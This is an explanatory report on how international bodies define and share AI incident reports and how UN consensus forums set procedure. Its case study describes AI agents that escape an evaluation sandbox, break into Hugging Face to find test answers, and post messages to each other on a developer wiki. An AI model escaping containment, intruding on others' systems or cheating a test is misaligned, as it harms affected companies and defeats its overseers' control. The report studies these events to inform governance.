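# How international bodies set the rules for reporting AI incidents and for who takes part

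## What is an AI incident report, and why would it cross a border?

An AI incident report describes an event in which an AI system led to harm. The company that built or ran the system usually sends it to a public authority responsible for collecting such reports. Governments want these reports because AI companies know much more than governments do about how the systems fail, and may be reluctant to publicise their own failures.

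No single international body oversees AI incident reports. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, has written definitions. The G7 and several United Nations forums deal with parts of the subject, the United States and China plan their own channel, and some national laws require companies to report at home. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, the UN offers a place to coordinate, standards bodies write technical requirements, governments make and enforce the rules, and independent evaluators check compliance. Who holds which power is still unsettled. In September 2026, twenty-two leaders, including those of Canada, Germany and Australia, asked governments to share reports of serious incidents. The United States and China, home to most developers of the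 most advanced models, did not sign.

### Incidents, hazards and disasters

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, set out the OECD's vocabulary, which rests on a comparison of more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments. An AI incident, in their text, is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these harms:

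- (a) injury or harm to people's health, including their mental health;
- (b) disruption to the running of critical infrastructure;
- (c) human rights violations, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, workers' rights and intellectual property;
- (d) damage to property, to communities or to the environment.

The definition of a serious AI incident has the same structure but requires more severe harm. The harm must be a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources.

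An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Near misses count as hazards. A serious AI hazard is one that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster.

Perset and Aranda add two clarifications. Financial and reputational damage to an organisation counts as harm to property, and each jurisdiction may decide what "serious" means. The definitions therefore specify no number of casualties or sum of money. They give governments common terms but not a reporting threshold (the level of harm or risk at which someone must or should report).

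Other definitions of "incident" differ from the OECD's. The AI Incident Database, a public register, also counts alleged harms and near misses as incidents, whereas the OECD classes a near miss as a hazard. The European Union's AI Act defines only serious incidents. Its wording is close to the OECD's, but it includes any infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, even a minor one.

### The Hugging Face break-in

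In July 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking and had confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without open internet access. Around 9 July the models, running as agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves), escaped through a previously unknown software flaw. From 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, and looked there for the answers to the test. OpenAI found evidence of the escape only on 18 or 19 July. This chronology comes from *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien.

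By then Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion and, on 16 July, published an account of it without knowing whose models were behind it. OpenAI discovered its role almost by accident. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs how this happened from a conference talk by the company. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. No reporting authority linked the intrusion to OpenAI. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) publicly named its models as the source, and a week later it added that they had also used four accounts on four other services.

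This was an AI incident under the OECD's definitions. The definition covers development as well as use, so it applies even though OpenAI was only testing. The incident also caused actual harm, which fits category (d), harm to property. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, and the company had to rebuild machines and replace credentials across its systems.

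The OECD's own monitor, which automatically collects and labels incidents from news coverage, reached the same label for two different reasons. The entry for 21 July, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), gives disruption of critical infrastructure as the harm. A later entry on the same attack, OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), gives harm to property. Software wrote both explanations, and the OECD warns readers not to take them as its official view. Harm to property is the safer reading, because whether a platform for AI models is critical infrastructure depends on national law.

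The incident was certainly not a disaster. Nobody died or was injured, and Hugging Face repaired its systems, so the disruption was not irreversible. It could count as serious only if it caused "serious harm to property", and that depends on where a country sets the threshold.

The episode also contained hazards. If OpenAI had caught the agents on 9 or 10 July, before they touched anyone else's systems, the escape would have been a near miss. Hugging Face also distributes software and models to many others, so tampering with those could have spread the damage widely, though the company found no evidence of tampering. A reporting system that collects only harm that has already happened would have had nothing to record until the break-in, two days after the escape.

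### Four activities that people call "reporting"

Information about an event like this can travel by several routes, which differ in purpose and speed. Some of the distinctions below come from the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides that the industry body presented in May 2026 at a workshop of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The slides cover a company's dealings with its own authorities and peers. The table adds public registers and notification between governments, which the slides do not cover.

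| Activity | What it is for | Who sends and who receives | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting to an authority | Oversight: the authority learns that a qualifying event has happened | Company to a designated public body | After the event, within a fixed period |
| Notification between governments | Early warning, so that another country can protect itself | One government to another, or to an international body | At once, before the facts are complete |
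| Information sharing | Collective learning and prevention | Developers, researchers, governments and civil society, in all directions | Continuously, whether or not anything has gone wrong |
| Public register | A lasting record that anyone can search | Editors, volunteers or software, to the public | From days to months, with later corrections |

Reporting deadlines vary. California gives developers 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (statute text on Counsel Stack). The EU's code of practice for AI developers sets a limit of 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution (summarised by the Future of Life Institute, 2025).

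Officials, like most people, use the words for these activities loosely. When the European Commission confirmed on 23 July that OpenAI had told it about Hugging Face, its spokesman called the message a notification, as quoted in EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. Here, a notification is a message between governments. What OpenAI sent was at most an incident report, and it is hard to tell whether it was even that. In a later case, the Commission's AI Office knew about another OpenAI security incident, the "RubyGems" one, and was in contact with the company, but OpenAI had filed no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The difference matters because an informal conversation may tell officials a lot but does not necessarily produce the record of causes and remedies that a formal report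 requires.

The Frontier Model Forum is worried about the opposite confusion. Its slides warn against information-sharing schemes that trigger reporting duties by accident, and against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. The Forum has an interest here, since the companies it speaks for would have to file the reports. The first warning still seems right, because an engineer who suspects that a routine exchange about a weakness might count as a legal filing will share less. On deadlines, Arnold and Llerena (2026) propose an obvious compromise in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* for cases where fast reporting would interfere with containing the damage. The company sends a bare notice first and the full report once the event is over. The slides also separate information sharing and reporting from incident response, which is the work of containing the damage and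 recovering from it. A duty to report does not create the capacity to do that work.

Public registers are useful mainly for gathering scattered facts. The AI Incident Database's *OpenAI Models Reportedly Compromised Hugging Face Production Infrastructure During Cybersecurity Evaluation* links to 12 published reports and includes a dated chronology that runs to late September. One of those reports covers the agents' compromise of a customer of a second firm, Modal Labs in New York. But registers depend on what is already public, and they can overstate it. The OECD monitor's July entry states that no customer data was stolen, although Hugging Face was still checking when it published its disclosure five days earlier. There is also no single register. In slides for the same NIST workshop, the AI Incident Database counted about 23 entities active in incident reporting.

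### Why national reporting leaves gaps

A company might develop a model in one country and run it on servers in a second. If the model harms a firm in a third, the only authority with a legal right to a report might be in a fourth. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarizes a closed discussion among 36 experts in December 2025, describes a similar problem involving three countries. Some participants warned that such incidents may not be covered by any jurisdiction.

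Each country in the example has part of the information. The victim's government can see the damage but may not know who caused it. When Hugging Face went to the police, it could not name the model or its developer. The developer's government could demand an explanation if its law covers the event. The country with the servers may have technical records without knowing that they matter. Confidentiality rules may stop the authority that receives a report from passing it on.

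In a similar case from the same summer, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German collaborative site for developers, to post messages for one another between 11 May and 2 July 2026. Four security researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). An American company had built the agents, the affected site was German, and the incident report went to the Commission in Brussels, whose spokesman would not say when it had arrived. In Australia, an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal.

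Whether an incident must be reported depends on which law applies, as the Hugging Face case shows. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that California's law did not require a report. Arnold and Llerena call the matter "far from clear". California, New York and Illinois define the same four categories of reportable "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm at a level this case did not reach. The fourth covers a model that uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It was not publicly known in July whether the agents had deceived anyone in that sense, so Arnold and Llerena's more cautious answer is better. Covino and colleagues think the case probably fell below the state thresholds.

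In Europe, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Other lawyers doubt that the Act applied, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, a Commission official thinks the Act can apply once a model breaks out of its test and affects the EU market.

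Reports might not need to cross borders if companies reported incidents wherever they caused harm. To some extent this happened. Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic, a rival developer with similar incidents, had both informed them before going public, according to TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI*. The National (2026) could not establish whether OpenAI had told the US federal cybersecurity authorities, though a company spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other government bodies.

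Direct reporting, however, works only if the company knows whom it has harmed and the harmed country has a law that applies to the company. OpenAI was still identifying affected accounts two weeks after the attack, and many countries lack such a law. A government that already has the report could solve both problems by notifying the harmed country. Arnold and Llerena point to one existing route, Article 78(5) of the AI Act, which permits such sharing with countries outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements.

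Not everyone at the Future Society's meeting thought common international rules were achievable, because countries differ so much in risk tolerance, institutions and geopolitical position. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* takes a more modest approach, offering 29 shared criteria while letting each country keep its own laws.

### The vocabulary of procedure

States must agree on any arrangement for passing reports between countries, and they do so in forums with their own working rules. Suppose a UN forum schedules a session on the Hugging Face break-in.

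**Modalities** are the forum's agreed rules for who attends, who speaks, how it makes decisions and what it publishes. For example, they would determine whether Hugging Face may describe the attack in person or only in writing.

In UN usage, a **stakeholder** is any participant other than a government or an intergovernmental organisation. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a university laboratory would all be stakeholders. The OECD consulted separate advisory groups for business, civil society and trade unions on its incident definitions.

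**Accreditation** is the formal permission a stakeholder needs to attend a session. A digital-rights charity, for example, would apply for it beforehand. Under a **non-objection rule**, the charity gets in only if no state objects, so one government could keep it out.

**Consensus** means that a decision passes without a vote because no participating state formally objects. If the forum drafted a common reporting form, a single delegation could block it by objecting, no matter how many others wanted it. The form could still pass if some delegations disliked it, as long as none of them formally objected.

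A **point of contact** is an official or office that a government designates to send and receive incident messages. If investigators in Washington found that an escaped AI agent had entered a hospital network in Canberra, they would call Australia's point of contact.

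## Which international bodies deal with AI incidents, and what may each decide?

No international body can order a company to report an AI incident, or order a government to pass a report on. Six international arrangements relate to the subject: the OECD, the G7's voluntary reporting framework for AI developers, the UN's annual Dialogue on AI, its Scientific Panel on AI, its separate forum on cybersecurity, and a network linking several governments' AI testing institutes. Most of these bodies have no way to accept an incident report. The planned channel between the United States and China is separate from all six.

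### The OECD

The OECD is based on a 1960 convention and has 38 member countries. Its governing Council acts by mutual agreement. A member can abstain without blocking the others, but the result then does not apply to it. The Council can adopt decisions, which are legally binding on members, and recommendations, which are not, though members expect one another to follow them. It has addressed AI through a non-binding instrument, the 2019 Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, which contains the OECD's principles for trustworthy AI. Non-member countries can also sign up to it.

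The OECD's work on incidents has less formal weight than the Recommendation because it issued its definitions and 29 reporting criteria as papers, which no government has to apply. The Council could turn them into a recommendation or a binding decision, but all 38 members would have to agree or abstain.

Companies do not have to report AI incidents to the OECD either. Its monitor relies on news coverage, so a regulator cannot use it to share a confidential report with other governments.

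The OECD has influence because others use its work. The Future Society, for example, built its closed expert session on serious incidents around the OECD's monitoring and reporting work. Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the OECD's Secretary-General, Mathias Cormann, stressed coordinated transparency and incident reporting at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

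### The G7's Hiroshima Process

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. The G7 has no founding treaty or secretariat, and its leaders publish what they can all accept. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, they launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. In the code, the G7 asks developers to work towards responsible information sharing and incident reporting among themselves and with governments, civil society and academia.

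The reporting framework came later, in February 2025. It is a questionnaire run by the OECD, which publishes companies' answers about how they assess risks, protect their models and manage incidents. The name is misleading for anyone interested in incidents, because companies report on their management practices, not on particular events. A company could describe its incident procedures fully and honestly without mentioning any incident it has had. OpenAI had no reason to use the framework in July 2026.

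Many countries and companies support the process, but this support requires little of them. At the AI Dialogue in Geneva that month, Japan's delegate said that about 70 countries and regions had endorsed the Hiroshima principles, and France's delegate said that 56 companies had signed up to them. Both figures come from the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, an automatic transcript with no official status. Endorsing principles is much easier than answering a detailed questionnaire in public, so these figures don't show how many companies disclose anything about incidents.

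Officials updated the framework in May 2026, around a meeting of digital ministers, but the G7's leaders have paid it little attention lately. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the texts the leaders adopted at Évian in June did not mention the Hiroshima Process. The leaders discussed incident sharing there, along with supply chains and AI infrastructure. Tanner and colleagues list nine declarations from the summit but no agreement on sharing incidents.

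Japan is also trying to connect the framework to other regions' rules. Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, said in Geneva that Japan was comparing it point by point with the guidance of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The two had far more similarities than differences, and most of the differences had social or cultural causes.

Syed Ahmed of the Indian technology company Infosys was less optimistic about such comparisons. His company had tried to match different AI rules automatically and found it hard. He gave the example of transparency, which in an ISO standard means that a developer can explain its model, but under the EU's AI Act means supplying evidence such as system logs. The meaning of "incident" also varies, so two countries could adopt matching forms and still collect reports of different kinds of events.

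### What resolution 79/325 allows

The UN General Assembly established both the AI Dialogue and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. Both bodies may deal only with non-military AI.

The AI Dialogue is open to all 193 UN member states and to stakeholders. It meets once a year for up to two days, alternately in Geneva and New York, to discuss cooperation and share best practices and lessons learned. The word "incident" does not appear in the resolution, but incident reporting would fit under several of the themes the Assembly listed, including the safety of AI systems, the compatibility of national approaches, and transparency and accountability. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country,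 choose each session's main topics, so they could put incident reporting on the agenda without changing the resolution.

The resolution provides for two kinds of outcome, and they differ in who has to agree:

- After every Dialogue, the co-chairs write a summary. The resolution does not require governments to negotiate or approve it, so the summary commits none of them to anything.
- For the second Dialogue only, the co-chairs must also hold "intergovernmental consultations to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI internationally. Governments would negotiate these understandings, and the co-chairs would take stakeholders' contributions into account.

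The 2026 session could therefore produce only a summary. The 2027 session may produce common understandings agreed among governments, but the Assembly asked only for understandings about priority areas, which would fall short of a reporting procedure. It described them as input to the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement on digital cooperation in which UN members first promised to start the Dialogue. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, and neither would the common understandings.

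The Dialogue is not a useful place to send an incident report, because it has no standing office to handle one. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to find staff support for the Dialogue within existing resources. A government that wanted to warn others through the Dialogue on 13 July 2026, the last day of the Hugging Face break-in, would have had to wait almost ten months for the next session.

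The Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General proposes a list of members after an open call for candidates, and the General Assembly appoints them. The Assembly appointed the current members by recorded vote. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, UN staff are ineligible, and candidates must disclose any conflicts of interest. The Panel publishes one summary report a year, which it presents at the Dialogue, and shorter briefs on particular themes. Its co-chairs may also brief the General Assembly up to twice a year.

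The Assembly told the Panel to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Tanner and colleagues report that the Panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies in the first report, saying this would politicise the evidence. So the Panel will probably not tell governments to set up a reporting system. But it could tell them how well existing systems work, since one of its planned briefs covers how effective governance instruments are.

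The Panel's job is to synthesise existing research, and the resolution gives it no power to investigate an incident or demand a company's records. If national authorities keep reports confidential, the Panel would see only the information from them that those authorities chose to release. A Panel member explained in Geneva that solid evidence of harm tends to arrive after the technology has moved on. Faster incident data would help, but the Panel has to rely on others to collect it.

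### What delegates said about incidents in July 2026

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Delegations came from 163 countries, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. All 193 UN member states could attend, but about thirty sent nobody. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a commentary by three legal scholars, reports nearly 170 states and more than 4,200 participants, while CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants.

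Incident reporting came up several times on the second morning, in the session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. A science adviser in the foreign ministry of the United Arab Emirates said that various monitors track failures independently and voluntarily but do not recognise one another's work, and that there is no "guaranteed path" for a lesson from one country to reach regulators in another before the same failure happens there. She also said that there was no legal duty to report, which is true across borders but overlooks the laws in California and the EU.

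Costa Rica, which co-chaired the session, made the proposal with the nearest deadline. It wants governments to make progress before the 2027 Dialogue on a few practical items, including interoperable incident reporting, shared terminology, comparable risk classifications, consistent documentation and testing in many languages. "Interoperable" here means countries keep their own systems but make their reports compatible, which is close to the OECD's approach.

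Latvia also asked for minimum compatibility, and wanted it to cover incidents that affect the integrity of data. While gathering text to train a multilingual model, its developers had to filter out millions of articles from a coordinated disinformation network, and they had no channel for warning others. In the OECD's terms, poisoned data that nobody has yet trained a model on would be a hazard, so meeting Latvia's request would require a system that accepts warnings as well as reports of harm.

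The Center for Responsible AI, at an Indian institute of technology, described structured incident reporting as central to global AI governance. It is developing a framework for capturing, classifying and analysing incidents and, where possible, resolving them. It wants reporting to begin at the grassroots and everyone who builds or deploys a system to share responsibility. A member of the Scientific Panel from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, suggested that working groups map different incident taxonomies onto one another. Trusted organisations could then combine evidence from many countries while protecting confidential information.

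Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that studies bias in AI, pointed to a different gap in reports, which describe the model but leave out the people it harmed. She argued that unless a report records who they are, it will be of little use later for compensating them or remedying the harm in other ways.

None of these speakers asked the UN to collect the reports itself. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, described the Dialogue as a "horizontal" forum where countries learn from each other, without top-down control. Delegates disagreed about where common rules should come from. Pakistan said that a few states and firms were setting safety standards, and it wanted the work done under the UN, with all countries as equals. Australia preferred to build on existing efforts, such as ISO's standards and the Hiroshima Process. France took a middle position.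 It wanted governments to draw on the OECD and other forums, and UN organisations to take a leading role in drafting common standards. An incident form taken directly from the OECD would suit Australia better than Pakistan.

These were short prepared statements, and nobody negotiated over them. The session also closed two days before OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment, so the delegates who discussed incident reporting could not consider the case that has since dominated the subject.

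The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, released their 18-page summary on 8 September. An abstract in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where views are beginning to converge: the promise and wider implications of AI, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. Incident reporting is not listed, though the fourth area's call for "inclusive and interoperable approaches" could cover it.

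The low profile of incident reporting fits what governments had said they wanted. More than 1,500 written submissions came in before the session. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Tanner and colleagues. After comparing the statements made in Geneva, scholars writing for EJIL: Talk! concluded that access to AI technology and the capability to govern it formed the only recurring theme that could lead to commitments. They found countries divided over human rights, and calls for coordinated regulation with little to support them.

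Incident reporting might do better as a form of capacity-building. The eTrade for all report on the July session lists it among the things developing countries need help with, along with evaluating AI systems and setting standards for buying them. Governments that would resist a duty to report might accept help setting up an office that can read reports.

### What comes next at the UN

On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed the next co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. An informal plenary is expected on 15 December 2026, although the UN's page on the second Dialogue does not list it. States exchange views at informal plenaries but do not adopt resolutions there.

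Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the months before May matter more than the Dialogue's two days, because governments will have to do most of their negotiating beforehand. The main difficulty it identifies is that including every country gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes it harder to agree on anything beyond the lowest common denominator. The same institute's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) suggests that the new co-chairs use the Panel's findings to guide the consultations. That could help incident reporting if the Panel's evidence shows that missing reports are a problem, but it would do little for an idea that the Panel does not examine.

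It is uncertain how long the Dialogue will last. Tanner and colleagues summarise a meeting at which experts said its mandate allows only one more session. However, the resolution makes the Dialogue annual, names venues only for 2026 and 2027, and allows the Assembly to decide during the review of the Global Digital Compact whether to continue the arrangements. Tanner and colleagues write that this review coincides with the May session, but the resolution places it in the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. Governments will therefore have to settle their common understandings before they know whether a third Dialogue will follow them up.

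Other bodies may act before they do. Twenty-nine countries have already signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed.

### The Global Mechanism on information technology

The Global Mechanism, a separate and permanent UN forum on the security of information and communication technologies, already deals with incidents, though not with AI incidents as such. States agreed on its design by consensus in July 2025, in the final report of the preceding working group, and it began work in 2026. All UN member states may take part, and they decide by consensus. The forum covers how states use these technologies: the threats they face, the rules of responsible behaviour, how international law applies, confidence-building measures and capacity-building.

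The Hugging Face attack falls largely outside that subject because one company's software attacked another company, and no government directed it. A state could still raise AI-driven hacking as a threat to international security, since an attack on a hospital or a power grid does the same damage whoever built the software. Some states want AI governance kept out of the Global Mechanism. They can point out that the UN now has a Dialogue for AI, but it excludes military uses. An incident involving a military AI system could therefore fall outside both.

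The Global Mechanism's nearest equivalent to a system for reporting incidents is a directory of points of contact for cyber incidents. Officials could use the directory without first deciding whether to call an intrusion an AI incident. The Mechanism does not collect incident reports from companies.

### The network of government AI institutes

The last and least formal body is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI models. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety, and the network followed that November. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,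 Evaluation and Science, though many people still use the old name. Seema Malhotra, a British minister, told the Geneva session that the United Kingdom currently chairs it.

The network works on measurement. In one joint exercise, each country tested language models in different languages with a common method, and the institutes compared results. The network can agree on how to run such tests and publish the findings, but it cannot bind its members or any company, and it has no mandate to receive incident reports. Unlike the diplomatic forums, its members have technical staff who could work out why a model misbehaved, which would help after an incident if somebody sent the institutes the details.

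### The six bodies compared

| Body | Members | Decision rule | Incident function | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | 38 countries | Mutual agreement; a member may abstain | Defines incidents, offers reporting criteria and monitors news coverage; no company has to report to it | Council decisions bind members; the papers on incidents do not |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | Seven countries and the EU; about 70 countries and regions endorse its principles | Agreement among all G7 members | Publishes companies' accounts of how they manage incidents; does not collect reports of single events | Voluntary |
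| AI Dialogue | Open to all 193 UN members, with stakeholders attending | Co-chairs write the summary; governments must agree on the common understandings of 2027 | Can discuss incident reporting; cannot receive reports | None |
| Scientific Panel | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | Resolution 79/325 sets no voting rule for its reports | Can assess published evidence; cannot investigate | None; it may not prescribe policy |
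| Global Mechanism | Open to all 193 UN members | Consensus | Directory of government contacts for cyber incidents; none specific to AI | Political commitments, not legally binding |
| Network of AI institutes | Ten founding members, including the EU | Members agree on joint work | None; tests models and compares methods | None |

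## How does a forum that works by consensus set its own rules?

A forum that works by consensus also adopts its own rules by consensus. Someone, usually the chair, proposes a text, and it passes if no state objects. This is hard in a new forum, because governments have to agree on procedures before they have a procedure for settling disagreements.

The Global Mechanism, the UN's cybersecurity forum, spent much of 2026 in that position. Its experience is only an analogy for AI incidents, but a fairly close one. Governments negotiating a common incident form at the UN would go through similar steps, and some of the diplomats might be the same. Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador to the UN, chairs the Global Mechanism, and a circular from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, lists her as a co-chair of the first AI Dialogue.

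### From draft to decision

Most of the negotiating happens before the formal meeting. Governments circulate "non-papers", which have no official status, to try out ideas without committing to them. The chair meets delegations one at a time, in groups and in open sessions. López held three open sessions, which she called town halls, before the July plenary.

The chair then writes a text. Delegations find it easier to accept a draft from her than one from a rival, and anyone who wants to change it has to persuade the others. In the Global Mechanism, the chair may propose a decision at any point in a plenary session once she has consulted states. She reminded delegates of this on 31 March, according to an automatic transcript of the meeting, United Nations' *Organizational Session, Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026).

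A forum can make some decisions outside its meetings through a silence procedure. Officials circulate a proposal with a deadline, and it passes unless a state objects in writing before then. The Global Mechanism used this procedure to accredit stakeholders. In the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), a transcript of the July plenary's opening, López explained that applications counted as approved unless a government objected in writing by noon on 20 May. Silence procedures save meeting time, but they make it easier to object, since a government can do so by letter without facing the other delegations.

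Adoption in the meeting takes seconds and involves no roll call. The chair asks whether she may take it that the forum wishes to adopt the document, waits, and declares, "Hearing no objections, it is so decided." Sometimes she asks the forum only to "take note" of a document or plan, which acknowledges it without approving it.

After a decision, a government may put its own interpretation on record or disassociate itself from the decision. Disassociation leaves the decision in force but signals that the government does not regard itself as having agreed. When the forum elected López on 30 March, Russia took the milder step of objecting to how the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs had handled the run-up to the election. It voiced "deep disquiet" but did not block her, according to Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*.

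### Consensus, unanimity and voting

Unanimity requires every state to approve a text, while consensus requires only that no state objects. Under consensus, a government can therefore let through a text it would never have voted for and tell its public that it never endorsed the text. Many UN agreements depend on governments being able to do this.

The difference disappears once a state is willing to object. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* describes the rule as a de facto veto for any state. Global Partners Digital (2026), a digital-rights organisation, warns that reading "consensus-based" as a demand for unanimity could slow the forum down and weaken what it agrees. In July, during an argument over stakeholders, Mexico's delegate said that consensus means looking for the solution with the most support and doesn't entitle one state to block.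 This is good advice for delegations, but it leaves open what a chair should do when one of them objects anyway.

Most UN bodies can vote when they fail to reach consensus. The Global Mechanism, as a subsidiary of the General Assembly, inherited the Assembly's rules of procedure, which provide for majority voting. On 31 March, however, delegates affirmed those rules on the understanding that the forum would take all its decisions by consensus. A proposal that lacks consensus therefore stays unadopted while the chair keeps consulting. For example, under the rules on contested stakeholders, published by the Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), the chair may propose accrediting them if she finds consensus. If she doesn't, she continues with "further informal consultations, as appropriate". The rules set no deadline for these consultations, so governments that are content with the status quo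 only have to wait.

A majority could in principle take a dispute back to the General Assembly, which does vote. But the losing side might then no longer see the forum as its own, which the consensus rule is meant to prevent.

### March 2026: no agenda

At the organisational session on 30 and 31 March, delegates did little more than elect López, affirm the consensus rule and note the dates of the year's meetings. Christina Rupp, a cybersecurity policy researcher, explains in Binding Hook's *From launch to delivery, the UN's new cybersecurity mechanism faces old divides* (2026) that they had only twelve hours of meetings, and that no chair-designate could convene informal talks beforehand because a rival candidate for chair had emerged in the preceding weeks.

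They failed to adopt an agenda for the plenary sessions. López had drafted one to run until 2029, with an item listing the forum's five subjects. Iran and Russia wanted the item to copy one paragraph of an earlier consensus report word for word. Russia called this largely a technical problem. Rupp thinks it was more than that, because the change would have replaced a neutral reference to "international law" with wording about gaps in the law and possible new binding obligations, which Russia has long wanted and Western governments oppose.

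López asked whether the forum wished to update the agenda as Iran proposed. The European Union said it could not accept this because singling out one paragraph would reopen what states had already negotiated. Canada supported the original draft. The United States did not want to settle the agenda before July. So Western governments used the consensus rule to block an Iranian and Russian amendment, just as Iran and Russia had used it to block the chair's draft. López concluded that there was no agreement and promised more consultations.

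### Who appoints the co-facilitators?

The second dispute began minutes after delegates affirmed the consensus rule. The forum has two thematic groups, one on security threats and one on capacity-building, which are meant to discuss practical problems in detail and send recommendations to the plenary. López announced that she planned to appoint two co-facilitators for each group, one from a developed and one from a developing country.

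Russia replied that delegates had just agreed to take every decision, including procedural ones, by consensus. It argued that co-facilitators are officials and therefore need the approval of all states. It cited the UN committee that negotiated the cybercrime convention, where member states had elected the officers. It also argued that the groups were informal only because some people would attend online. China, Belarus, Cuba and Nicaragua also wanted the co-facilitators approved by consensus.

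Iran also argued from the drafting history. An early draft of the forum's rules let the chair appoint the facilitators, but states removed the clause because they could not agree on it. Iran's delegate raised this again in July and concluded that states had deliberately withheld that power from the chair. He also said that the co-facilitators' work was substantive, since the groups draft recommendations, and that general UN practice cannot override rules that states negotiated for a particular forum.

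Russia also objected to giving developed countries half of the four posts. It estimated that they make up at most a fifth of the UN's membership, and thought three of the posts should go to the global South. It also considered candidates unfit to act as neutral arbiters if their countries publicly blame others for cyberattacks without evidence.

López defended her plan by citing General Assembly practice. The Assembly's President appoints co-facilitators to guide negotiations, as a recent Assembly resolution recognises, and she saw no reason why the chair of a subsidiary body should not do the same. She said the cybercrime committee was a poor precedent because its rules provided for an elected bureau. Her co-facilitators would serve in a personal capacity and under her direction. Above all, she wanted to start work after years of preparation for the forum.

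She had broad support that extended beyond Western governments. Nigeria recalled that the African Group had asked her to nominate the co-facilitators. Egypt's delegate said people would hold her accountable after two years, so she needed a team quickly. Mexico supported her prerogative on the understanding that the plenary would keep the final say over substance. Algeria also wanted the appointments made quickly, but thought informal consultations could achieve this without giving up consensus.

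Iran's account of the drafting, if accurate, weakens the chair's case more than the general appeals to consensus do, because it means states considered giving her this power but could not agree to do so. But they did not agree to elect the co-facilitators either. The final text leaves the question open, so López followed the Assembly's usual practice.

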